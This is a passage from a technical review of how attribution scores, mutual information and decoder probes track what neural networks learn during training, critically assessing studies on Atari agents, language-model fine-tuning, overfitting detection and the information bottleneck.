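$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in P_o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

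where $X$ is the set of reference inputs, $S$ the neurons kept, $R_k(x)$ the relevance of neuron $k$ to the output, $P_o$ the pixels belonging to the object, and $R_p^{(k)}(x)$ the relevance of pixel $p$ to neuron $k$. Suppose the output score is 10, with a relevance of 6 in one neuron and 4 in another. If half of the first neuron's relevance and a quarter of the second's goes to the ball, the ball gets $6 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 0.25 = 4$, or 40% of the total. For the video games, the LRP rule counted only positive contributions, so the profile leaves out evidence against an action.

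Beylier and colleagues used 50 reference inputs per game, each made up of four consecutive frames. They drew them from the play of ten untrained and ten trained agents, and accepted only frames in which every listed object was visible and none overlapped. In the game Breakout, they repeated the analysis with freshly collected inputs. The overall curves were similar, although some of the shares differed in size partway through. Roughly half of the fixed set comes from agents that have already finished training, which is a practical drawback for monitoring because a developer working on a new game would have to get such frames some other way for the first run.

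The main experiment trained ten agents for each combination of four learning algorithms and four Atari games (Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman), all with the same network design. A2C and PPO adjust the probabilities of actions directly, using recent play. DQN and QR-DQN learn to predict the future reward from each action and train on a store of past play called a replay buffer.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Under all four algorithms, attribution moved early in training from the bricks and the score display towards the ball and paddle. This happened before scores improved noticeably, so the shift was an earlier sign of learning than the score. The other three games had similar early dynamics. If attribution stayed on the score display, that might be an early sign that a run won't learn, but the study did not test this.

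The algorithms diverged later in training. Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in average reward $r$ over ten games,

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{recoloured}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

so that −1 means the agent lost its entire score. They did this for every agent at intervals of a million training steps.

| Algorithm | Share of attribution on bricks | Final score | Change in reward after recolouring |
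|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | about 20% | about 400 | about 0 |
| PPO | about 20% | about 400 | about 0 |
| DQN | about 60% | about 200 | close to −1 |
| QR-DQN | about 60% | about 400 | close to −1 |

Altering the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect under any algorithm. The QR-DQN results are the strongest reason to track attribution, because the agents' fragility did not show in their ordinary scores, which were about as high as those of the A2C and PPO agents.

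The profile alone did not establish the fragility. Bricks matter in Breakout, and an agent could have a 60% brick share because it relied on their positions and not their colour. The profile suggested which object to change, and the recolouring test showed that the colour mattered. The results also do not establish that the brick share rose before the agents became fragile. As far as the evidence goes, the two developed together, and the failure appeared only in the altered game.

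An experiment that varied the replay buffer from 100 stored transitions to a million gives further evidence that attribution and fragility are linked. The brick share was about 60% with the largest buffers and about 25% with small ones, and DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks at a similar score. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents. It is encouraging that attribution and fragility moved together, though the buffer size might affect each separately.

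Random seeds alone don't explain these differences. In all four games, profiles from the same algorithm resembled one another much more than profiles from different algorithms, with separation scores of 0.80 to 0.93, where 1 is complete separation. The reported p-value was 0.01 in every game, the smallest possible with 99 random reshufflings. Each algorithm also had its own settings, such as the size of the replay buffer, so the differences may come from the settings as much as from the learning rule.

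### Two balls and moving buttons

Beylier and colleagues next built three versions of Pong to test how the reward affects the profile. The first had one ball. The second added a second ball that carried no reward, and in the third the agent gained a point for hitting the extra ball and lost one for missing it. They trained 50 A2C agents on each version.

Agents in the second version gave most of their attribution to the ball that earned points, but kept some on the worthless one. In the third version, agents gave more attribution to the extra ball than to the original. The researchers tested 20 agents per version in 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of attribution. Those from the second version sometimes chased the worthless ball, a minor unintended strategy indicated by their attribution profiles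 before the test.

The extra ball's movement also differed, along with the reward. The ball bounced off the opponent's paddle in the second version but passed through it in the third, which may account for part of the change in attribution.

During training, attribution went first to the displayed scores, then to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle, and last to the agent's own paddle. Attribution to the agent's own paddle rose at the same time as play improved, so in this case it gave no early sign of the improvement. The agent may have used the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the first ball rather than for tactical reasons, because the game moves that paddle to the ball's height. Such an agent would play well only until the opponent moved differently, so changing the opponent's movement would be an easy test.

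In the last experiment, a simulated arm with 26 muscles had to press one of four buttons according to the colour of a display. The agent received a camera image and signals from its own joints and muscles (proprioception), and proprioception got the larger share of the attribution. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were, since the buttons never moved. They trained ten more agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. After 50 million steps, the buttons got a larger share of the attribution in these agents than in agents trained with fixed buttons (p = 0.009).

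The researchers take this as support for the idea that the original agents had overfitted to the fixed layout, but the support is fairly indirect. The agents with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average, against 76.4 for those with fixed buttons, so the experiment compares agents that had not mastered their task with agents that had. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the *original* agents and count how often they missed.

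### Agreement between attribution methods

Because attribution methods often disagree, Beylier and colleagues repeated the main analyses with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input) and a perturbation method that blurs small patches of the screen. Every method showed the early shift in Breakout, the heavy reliance of DQN and QR-DQN on the bricks, and the preferences between the two Pong balls. They repeated the moving-button analysis with only the gradient. The buttons again received more attribution from the agents trained with moving buttons, but the difference was not statistically conclusive.

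The sizes of the shares were less consistent across attribution methods. SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO than the other methods did. In the Pong experiments, the three alternatives to LRP placed over 60% of their attribution on the background, which the usual profile leaves out, while LRP placed most of it on the objects. The alternatives also placed more on the agent's displayed score than LRP did, possibly because attribution spilled over from the paddle when it was near the top of the screen. The 20% and 60% in Breakout are therefore best read as values on LRP's scale, and the gap between the algorithms is much more reliable than either number.

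A feature's appearance also affects its share of attribution. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the Pong ball, it received considerably more attribution before any training. This fits Clark and colleagues' finding that conspicuous features attract attribution whether or not a network uses them, and is a good reason to plot each share against its value at step zero. Training with the larger ball also changed how its share developed, but Beylier and colleagues could not fully separate the larger ball's effect on the attribution method from its effect on the agent's strategy.

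A profile also does not capture relations between objects. An agent may well act on the distance between the ball and the paddle, or on the ball's speed, but the profile can only assign importance to the ball and the paddle.

### Language models during fine-tuning

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* shows when attribution shifts during the training of a language model, Olmo-3-7B-Think. The study followed prompts that the model failed at step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning (learning from example answers). The prompts came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. The study then examined twelve later checkpoints: eight from the same stage, one after training on preferences between answers, and three during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. At each one, it recomputed the attribution of the logit difference between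 the first wrong token and its correction.

Relevance scores here are positive when they favour the wrong token and negative when they favour the right one. The largest shift towards the right token came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, with another notable shift between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Both occurred mainly in the scores for the user's query and the part of the answer already written. The study interprets the early shift as the model responding more to the task and relying less on simply continuing its own text. Preference training pushed the scores for all parts of the prompt further towards the right token, while reinforcement learning changed them only modestly.

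Both shifts coincided with drops in the logit difference, and the study cites this as support. But some of the agreement follows from arithmetic, because the relevance scores divide up that same logit difference (apart from whatever the constants absorb) and so tend to fall when it does. Where the scores fell is more informative than the fact that they fell.

The selection of cases further limits the result. In the study's main experiments, on Qwen3 models, only 20.8% of the instruction-following failures gave a usable pair of tokens. Most of the rest were excluded because the researchers found no replacement token that corrected the answer. The Olmo experiment also depended on such pairs, so it describes failures that a single token can fix and provides little evidence about those that build up over many steps. Because every case began as a failure, the experiment tracks recovery. To test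 whether attributions can warn of a failure, a study would need to start with prompts that an early checkpoint answered correctly and a later one got wrong, then check whether the attributions changed in between.

*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) measured how much a model's attributions drifted over the epochs of fine-tuning. The drift levelled off at epoch 3 in every run, and accuracy changed only slightly afterwards. The study presents this as attribution settling early, but accuracy was also almost flat by then, so it isn't clear that attribution settled first.

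In a second experiment, the researchers planted a shortcut by putting a made-up token that matched the label in front of 80% of the training examples. The validation set (held-out examples for checking the model during training) contained no such tokens. Attribution to the planted tokens, measured on 200 training examples that contained them, peaked at about the time the drift levelled off, while validation accuracy stayed high. Attribution was useful here because accuracy on clean text could hardly have revealed the problem. But stable attributions do not show that a model is learning the task properly, since this model's apparent reliance on the shortcut was greatest at about the time its attributions settled. The researchers also knew which tokens to watch. To count fully as a warning, the attribution peak would also have to predict how badly the model does when the tokens are misleading.

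### Signs of overfitting

A network overfits when it learns the noise in its training data, so it keeps improving on that data while its performance on new data stalls or gets worse. Two groups have looked for signs of overfitting in attributions.

Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions during Training of Neural Networks*, made an early attempt with image classifiers. They computed LRP and Grad-CAM maps throughout training on small pictures of clothing and on small colour photographs, using both images from the training set and new ones. They reduced each map $A$ to two numbers:

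$$\lVert A \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

The norm on the left measures how large the scores are overall, and the entropy on the right how evenly they are spread.

Terzieva and colleagues found that the norm rose and the entropy fell during training whether or not the model generalised well, so neither trend is useful for detecting overfitting. The rise in the norm is not very surprising, since raw LRP scores grow with the network's output.

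The correlation coefficients differed depending on whether the model was overfitting. This is worth investigating, but the presentation's examples were a model that fit the clothing pictures well and one that slightly overfit the photographs, so the difference could come from the data instead of the overfitting. The Grad-CAM values were too volatile to give significant results.

Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, make a much stronger claim, that their method can predict the onset of overfitting. The method computes four numbers for each input feature from the first and second derivatives of the output. Two of them matter most here:

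$$I_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|\right], \qquad S_i = \operatorname{Var}_x\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The impact $I_i$ is the average size of the gradient, and the volatility $S_i$ is how much the gradient varies across inputs. If the gradient is 3 for every input, the impact is 3 and the volatility is 0. If it is 3 for half the inputs and −3 for the other half, the impact is still 3 but the volatility is 9. The remaining two numbers use second derivatives to measure how curved a feature's effect is and how much it depends on other features.

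The evidence for early warning comes from a network that predicts demand for rental bikes. Average volatility began to climb steeply around epochs 100 to 120, when performance on the validation data also stopped improving. Najafi and colleagues write in their summary that the rise "often precedes or coincides with" the plateau. In this run the two coincided, so volatility gave no earlier warning than the validation curve.

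Volatility also rose in a run that went well. A network trained on an artificial loan dataset reached an $R^2$ of 0.99, meaning that it accounted for 99% of the variation in the target, and the paper attributes the rise in this run to successful learning. A developer would probably need the validation curve to tell a good rise from a bad one, and the paper's own procedure for diagnosing a troubled run begins with the performance curves.

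Najafi and colleagues have a better case in their experiment on data leakage, where information about the answer gets into the inputs by mistake. They added a noisy copy of the target to a dataset of Californian house prices. The network reached an $R^2$ of 0.996 on both the training and validation data, because the leak was in both. The impact of the leaked feature rose sharply from the first epoch, while the other features stayed undeveloped. The measure of reliance showed a problem that the validation score did not, although many developers would be suspicious of a score that high, and a copy of the answer is about the easiest cue to detect.

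Their test on images used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. The researchers divided the impact in the centre of the picture, where the bird usually is, by the impact around the edges. They also tracked accuracy on the minority of birds with the wrong background.

| Epoch | Validation accuracy | Accuracy on mismatched birds | Centre-to-edge ratio |
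|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.572 | 0.212 | 1.154 |
| 5 | 0.681 | 0.322 | 0.702 |
| 9 | 0.656 | 0.299 | 0.403 |
| 15 | 0.643 | 0.299 | 0.388 |
| 20 | 0.649 | 0.302 | 0.356 |

The system flagged a drift towards the background at epoch 9. Of the epochs listed, both kinds of accuracy were highest at epoch 5, so the flag came after performance had started to fall. The paper is also unfinished, with one caption still containing a note to replace placeholder images with the real plots.

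A less strict threshold would have triggered an alert sooner, since the ratio had already dropped to 0.702 by epoch 5. But accuracy on the mismatched birds rose from 0.212 to 0.322 over those epochs, although growing reliance on the background should have lowered it. Either the network was learning about birds and backgrounds at the same time, or the centre of the picture is a poor proxy for the bird. An alert at epoch 5 would have interrupted the run while the network was still improving on the mismatched birds.

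## Mutual information between layers, inputs and labels

An attribution score measures how an input affects the output, so it misses information that a layer holds but that doesn't affect the output. Mutual information includes this, because it measures how many bits a layer carries about the input or the label, in whatever form. Researchers can plot it for every layer at every checkpoint. In 2017 such plots seemed to explain why deep networks do well on new data. That explanation has not held up well, largely because the usual estimates were measuring something other than mutual information, but a few readings remain useful.

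### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a variable with 4,096 equally likely values has 12 bits, because $2^{12} = 4096$. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

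where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains after learning $Y$. If half of the Dominoes pictures show coats and half show dresses, the label has 1 bit of entropy. Suppose a layer's activations allow only a guess at the garment, which is right 90% of the time for coats and for dresses. The remaining uncertainty is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.47$ bits, so the layer carries 0.53 bits about the label.

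Invertible transformations, such as doubling or rotating a layer's activations, leave mutual information unchanged, which avoids the problem of scale that complicates attribution scores. However, mutual information does not measure how easily a network can use the information. The toy last layer that computes $5a + 0.5b$ gives 5.5, 4.5, −4.5 or −5.5 for the four combinations of digit and garment, so its output carries the full bit about the garment. The network's answer depends only on the sign of that output, so the answer carries no information about the garment when digit and garment are unrelated.

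Another property is the data processing inequality. If $T_2$ depends on $X$ only through $T_1$, then $I(X;T_1) \ge I(X;T_2)$, because processing can destroy information about the input but can't create it. In a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, neither information about the input nor information about the label can grow from one layer $T_k$ to the next:

$$I(X;T_{k+1}) \le I(X;T_k) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(T_{k+1};Y) \le I(T_k;Y)$$

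Label information that disappears at the third layer is therefore unavailable to the fourth. (If some connections skip layers, $T$ has to include everything that passes to the later ones.)

### The information plane

The information bottleneck is a proposal for what a good representation should keep. It favours representations that minimise

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a bit about the label is worth. With $\beta = 5$, an extra bit about the input is worth keeping if it brings more than 0.2 bits about the label. The ideal layer for telling coats from dresses would carry exactly 1 bit, the garment, and nothing about the digit or the length of the sleeves.

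The information plane is a plot in which each layer at each epoch is a point, with $I(X;T)$ on the horizontal axis and $I(T;Y)$ on the vertical axis, so training traces one path per layer. The true values can't lie above the diagonal, since a layer gets all its information about the label through the input.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted these paths for a small network with tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. The input was 12 binary digits, giving 4,096 possible inputs, and the label was 0 or 1. The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. To estimate the information, they sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins and counted how often each pattern of bins occurred across all the inputs. They did this for 50 networks with different random starting weights.

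In networks trained on 85% of the inputs, the layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred epochs, then lost information about the input over the thousands of epochs that followed. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these phases fitting and compression. Compression began at around epoch 350, when the average gradient became small compared with its variation from batch to batch. They argued that the weights then move almost at random and that this movement removes irrelevant detail from the layers. They believed this compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

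Networks trained on only 5% of the inputs also compressed, but lost information about the label in the process. The estimates covered all 4,096 inputs, including those outside the training set, so the drop in label information looked very much like overfitting.

### The binning artefact

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) reproduced the result with tanh units, then replaced them with ReLU units, which output $\max(0, x)$ and are much more common in practice. With ReLU units, the compression disappeared, and the layers' estimated information about the input rose throughout training.

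A single tanh unit with two equally likely inputs, 2 and 3, illustrates the reason. The input has 1 bit of entropy, the unit outputs $\tanh(wx)$, and each of the 30 bins is 0.067 wide.

| Weight $w$ | Output for 2 | Output for 3 | Bins | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 16 and 16 | 0 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.380 | 0.537 | 21 and 24 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.995 | 30 and 30 | 0 bits |

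The true information is 1 bit in every row, because tanh is invertible and the exact output identifies the input. Yet the estimate rises and then falls as the weight grows, which resembles fitting followed by compression. With 300 bins, the outputs in the last row fall into bins 295 and 300, so the estimate is 1 bit again. A ReLU unit outputs $2w$ and $3w$, which move further apart as the weight grows, so they stay in separate bins once the gap between them exceeds the bin width.

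Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposal that random variation between batches causes compression. They removed this variation by training tanh networks on the whole training set at every step, and the networks still compressed. Compression wasn't consistently linked to good generalisation either. Linear networks didn't compress whether they generalised well or overfitted badly, and tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while overfitting.

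Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck* that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on a public review site that their critics didn't know how to estimate mutual information, and produced a ReLU network that did have two phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no such phases.

### Clustering instead of compression

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the compression in the earlier binned plots could not have been a fall in mutual information. In a tanh network without internal noise, almost any setting of the weights gives every input its own activation vector, so the true $I(X;T)$ is 12 bits for every layer of the 12-digit network at every epoch. (For inputs that vary continuously, it is infinite.) Even a layer with two units can hold all 12 bits, because its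 activations can differ in any decimal place. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins small enough, the curves converged to 12 bits.

They trained networks with a little random noise added to each hidden unit so that the information could change. Two activation vectors that lie closer together than the noise are hard to tell apart, so the information falls when vectors bunch together. In the fifth layer of the 12-digit tanh network, the vectors began to cluster around epoch 80 and the information dropped. The clusters consisted mostly of inputs from the same class.

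A penalty that kept the weight matrices nearly orthonormal, which limits how far a layer can stretch its input, prevented most of the clustering and nearly all of the compression. The network trained with the penalty reached 98% test accuracy, compared with 97% for the network without it. The unpenalised network's test loss started to rise at about epoch 3,200, while its fourth and fifth layers were compressing, but the penalised network had no such rise. This comparison covers only one pair of networks, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect if compression prevented overfitting.

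Binned entropy followed the same trends as the mutual information in these noisy networks. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore consider it a poor estimate of mutual information but a useful measure of clustering that takes little compute, at least in small networks. In a convolutional network for handwritten digits, binned entropy hardly changed because almost all of the 10,000 test images had their own pattern in every layer, even with only two bins per unit. The distances between activation vectors still showed clear clustering by class in the later layers.

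Lorenzen and colleagues instead trained networks whose activations could take only a small number of values, so the rounding was part of the network's own computation. This let them compute the information exactly for the 12-digit task. Every layer went through a fitting phase, and the output layer also compressed. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed, and only with tanh units. Real compression can therefore occur in such a network, but it depends on the activation function, as Saxe and colleagues had said.

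*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) lists 20 groups of experiments, of which six found compression, five did not and nine had inconsistent results. The review concludes that compression in the information plane is often geometric, meaning that activation vectors shrink or cluster, and that the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation is more convincing than the evidence for one. It also notes that planes from different estimators are not comparable, even though their axes have the same labels. Many of the apparently conflicting results may therefore not contradict each other.

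### Too few samples

Discrete activations make mutual information finite but don't guarantee a good estimate of it. Consider 20 binary neurons that each behave like an independent fair coin. They have $2^{20}$, or about a million, equally likely patterns, so their entropy is 20 bits. The standard "plug-in" estimator replaces each pattern's probability with its frequency in the sample. Among 1,000 samples, nearly every pattern occurs once and gets a probability of 1/1,000, which gives

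$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\frac{1}{1000}\log_2\frac{1}{1000} = \log_2 1000 \approx 9.97 \text{ bits}$$

The estimate can't go higher, whatever the true entropy. It also barely changes even when the true entropy changes a lot. If the neurons went from a million equally likely patterns to 4,096, the true entropy would fall by about 8 bits, but the estimate would fall only to about 9.73 bits.

The estimate of label information can make a layer look more informative than it is. If every sample has its own activation pattern, each pattern occurs with exactly one label, so the layer appears to determine the label perfectly, and even an untrained network would get the maximum score.

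Adding noise doesn't remove the sampling problem either. Goldfeld and colleagues derived a guarantee for their noisy networks, but it requires 4 billion samples to limit the error to about 1.2 bits. They found that 4 million were enough in practice, but this was for layers of at most ten or so units.

One of two checks that can expose a bad estimate is the data processing inequality, under which a layer cannot carry more information about the input than the layer that feeds it. Geiger cites a network in which a 12-unit layer appeared to carry more than the two-unit layer before it. The estimate for the two-unit layer was lower simply because that layer had fewer possible patterns of bins.

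The other check uses accuracy. With $M$ equally common classes and an error rate of $e$, Fano's inequality requires every layer that feeds the answer to satisfy

$$I(T;Y) \ge \log_2 M - h(e) - e\log_2(M-1)$$

where $h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. Geiger mentions a digit classifier with a reported accuracy of 96.93% and an estimated 1 bit of label information in its last layer. For ten classes, that accuracy requires at least 3.0 bits, so the estimate was at least 2 bits too low.

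### Binary networks

*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) is the most careful recent study. Nothnagel and Geiger used networks whose fully connected hidden layers output only 0s and 1s. They analysed only layers narrow enough for the plug-in estimator to be reliable, except for two in the 12-digit task that they flag as too wide. By their criterion, the required sample nearly quadruples with each extra neuron. The roughly 800 validation examples in the 12-digit task are enough for layers of up to seven neurons, and the 10,000 test images in a typical small image dataset are enough for up to ten.

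This casts doubt on several earlier results. For example, one group estimated the information in layers of 20 binary neurons from 60,000 images. Lorenzen and colleagues also applied their method to digits, with activations rounded to 8 bits. A layer of eight such units has about $10^{19}$ possible patterns, and Nothnagel and Geiger estimated that the general case requires about $10^{35}$ samples. A layer that uses few of its possible patterns would need far fewer samples, but a researcher can't know in advance whether a layer does this.

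Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks for 3,000 epochs each, on the 12-digit task and three image datasets: handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. Many of the runs used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, at up to ten different strengths. The measure of late compression was

$$\varrho = \frac{\hat I_{\max} - \bar I_{50}}{\hat I_{\max}}$$

where $\hat I_{\max}$ is the highest estimate of $I(X;T)$ during the run and $\bar I_{50}$ the average over the last 50 epochs. A layer that peaks at 8 bits and ends at 6 scores 25%.

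A large majority of the weight-decay experiments scored at least 25% on the compression measure, so compression was common. But the measure is positive for any run that doesn't end at its peak, and in the runs the paper plots, the peak came at the first epoch. In one digit classifier with 96.8% accuracy, most of the fall in mutual information occurred within the first hundred epochs, with no separate fitting phase before it. The layer's mutual information ended slightly above $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, which suggests the layer had settled on roughly one pattern per digit.

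The study found no consistent link between the information left at the end of training and generalisation. It correlated this information with validation accuracy separately for 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer. The correlation was significantly positive in 12 of them (including the two layers that were too wide) and significantly negative in four, while three showed no clear relationship. Even on the same handwritten digits, the correlation ranged from −0.76 in one architecture to 0.78 in another.

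Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can compress by dropping irrelevant detail or by dropping what the task needs, and the total information doesn't distinguish the two. This probably explains some of the strongest positive correlations, which come from architectures with a deliberately narrow layer of two to ten neurons. Two binary neurons, for example, have only four patterns, too few to separate ten classes. But this doesn't explain the architecture with the correlation of −0.76, where stronger weight decay raised the information and lowered the accuracy. They found that result surprising and left it for future work.

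In one clothing classifier, with an accuracy of 83.0%, the information in the last hidden layer fell at first, then rose towards the value in the layer before it. Since the last layer's pattern is a function of the previous layer's pattern, the two entropies can be equal only if the mapping between the patterns is one-to-one, in which case the last layer only relabels what it receives. Nothnagel and Geiger conclude that the layer had become redundant, but add that confirming this would require looking at the activations.

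I would be a little more cautious about the word "redundant".

A layer can be useful even if its mapping is one-to-one. Suppose it receives two bits $(a, b)$ and outputs $a$ together with a bit for whether $a$ and $b$ differ. The output carries the same information as the input, but only the output lets a weighted sum recover whether $a$ and $b$ differ. A better test of whether a layer is redundant is to remove it, retrain the output layer on the layer before it, and see whether accuracy drops.

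### Readings for monitoring a run

Compression of the whole input occurs in both good and bad training runs, so it is a poor warning sign, but it may be more useful as a sign of progress. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) trained small transformers on two algebra tasks where test accuracy improves long after the training error has vanished. The estimated information about the input began to fall at about the time that test accuracy began to improve, so the fall accompanied the improvement rather than predicting it. Because the layers are so wide and the computation has no noise, the fall may also reflect clustering.

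A fall in label information is more useful if the layer is narrow and the estimate comes from held-out data. Geiger notes that overfitting can appear on the information plane as a late fall in $I(T;Y)$ on validation data. The validation loss often shows the same problem, but comparing adjacent layers can also show where the information is lost.

Sakamoto and Sato (2024) studied this kind of information loss in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, using a kernel-based measure of dependence in place of mutual information. They compared ordinary training with a method that gives each block of layers its own loss function. On small colour photographs, a 50-layer network reached 94.8% accuracy with ordinary training and 89.9% with separate loss functions. Retraining the later layers of the second network together raised its accuracy only to 90.8%,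 which suggests that the early layers had already discarded information the task needed.

In networks with discrete activations, a layer can't carry more information about the label than its total entropy, so separating ten equally common classes takes at least 3.32 bits. If the entropy fell to 2.5 bits, the layer couldn't separate all ten classes, whatever the later layers did. With real-valued activations, a low binned entropy is weaker evidence of lost information, because it may only mean that the activations have shrunk relative to the bins. Repeating the estimate with smaller bins helps to tell shrinkage from a real loss.

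Measuring information about one part of the input can also be more informative than measuring it about the whole input. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the target. Total information about the input didn't fall, but information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while information about the 30 useful ones increased. Similarly, tracking the digit and the garment separately in the Dominoes classifier would show whether a layer was losing information about the garment while keeping the shortcut.

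None of these experiments showed that changes appear in mutual information earlier than in ordinary metrics, and the estimates are reliable only for layers far narrower than those of most modern networks. For wider layers, researchers increasingly measure what a decoder can recover from them, as Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) do in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*.

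## What a decoder can read from each layer

Mutual information is hard to estimate in wide layers and does not measure how easily a network can use the information. Many researchers therefore train a decoder, a small model that receives a layer's activations, and measure how well it recovers a label or the original input. This works in wide layers, but the result depends on the decoder as well as the layer.

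### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses encrypted messages to illustrate the problem. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so in Shannon's sense they carry as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does. A realistic eavesdropper gets almost nothing from them. Decryption makes the information usable without adding any Shannon information.

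Their definition starts from a set $\mathcal V$ of permitted decoders. If $f[x](y)$ is the probability that decoder $f$ gives to $y$ after receiving $x$, and $\varnothing$ stands for receiving nothing, then

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

The first quantity is the lowest average loss that any permitted decoder can reach, and the second is how much that loss falls when the decoder is given $X$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, this reduction equals ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear predictions with a fixed Gaussian error, it is proportional to $R^2$.

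Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, use a version that is easy to compute for a layer $Z$:

$$I_u(Z;Y) = H(Y) - L_{CE}$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the decoder's average loss, in bits, on examples it was not trained on. With ten equally common classes and a loss of 0.8 bits, the layer has $3.32 - 0.8 = 2.52$ usable bits about the class. Apart from sampling error, this can't exceed the true mutual information. It can be negative if the decoder overfits and makes confident mistakes on new examples.

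### The XOR example

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent random bits, and the label is $a$ XOR $b$, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A layer that holds $(a, b)$ has one full bit of Shannon information about the label. But if the four combinations are the corners of a square, the two with label 1 are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two. A linear probe can get at most three of the four right, or 75%.

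The probe does even worse when measured in bits. A logistic regression minimises its average loss here by giving every combination a probability of ½, so the usable information is zero.

Now suppose the next layer passes on $a$ and $b$ and adds their product $ab$. The weighted sum

$$a + b - 2ab$$

is 0 for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and 1 for $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so a linear probe gets 100%. The Shannon information is still one bit, as the data processing inequality requires, but the linearly usable information has risen from zero to one bit.

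A probe with its own hidden layer could compute $ab$ itself, so it would score 100% on both layers and hide the change. A curve of usable information over training is therefore meaningful only if every checkpoint gets the same kind of decoder, fitted in the same way.

### Relevant and irrelevant information

Kleinman and colleagues used a task in which part of the input is no longer needed partway through the network. The network receives the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard, and the colours of a left and a right target. It has to choose the target that matches the checkerboard's main colour. The target colours swap at random, so the network needs the main colour to work out the direction, left or right, but a layer that already holds the direction no longer needs the colour.

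After 100 epochs, the last layer of a small network had roughly 1 bit of usable information about the direction and almost none about the colour. In larger networks trained with 10 or 20 colours, usable information about the direction increased from layer to layer, as in the XOR example.

The starting weights affected what the last layer retained. When Kleinman and colleagues first trained networks for 20 epochs to name the colour, then trained them to name the direction, the last layer kept a good deal of colour information. Longer pretraining on colour also led to worse results on new examples.

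In a more realistic experiment, they trained an 18-layer image classifier on small colour photographs from ten classes, but only to tell whether the class number was even or odd. Usable information about the exact class rose early in training, although the network never received those labels. Around epoch 100 it began to fall, until the layer held no more than the even-or-odd answer implies. Validation accuracy rose during this fall, so usable information can decrease in a healthy run. A fall in information about the even-or-odd label would be more worrying.

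The later fall occurred only with batches of 128 or fewer pictures and with fairly large learning rates. It also didn't appear in a network trained to sort 100 classes into 20 groups. Pretraining that network on the 100 classes raised its validation accuracy from 83.5% to 85.6%, which Kleinman and colleagues take as evidence that acquiring and then discarding detail helps. But the pretrained network also received more detailed labels, which could explain the gain.

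### Reconstructing the input

A decoder can also try to rebuild the whole input, which doesn't require choosing a property in advance. Schneider (2022), in *The learning phases in NN*, used a layer's activations at iterations 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to train a linear classifier that predicted the label and a decoder that reconstructed the picture. Classification accuracy rose throughout training. The reconstruction error stayed flat for the first few iterations, then fell, and later rose again.

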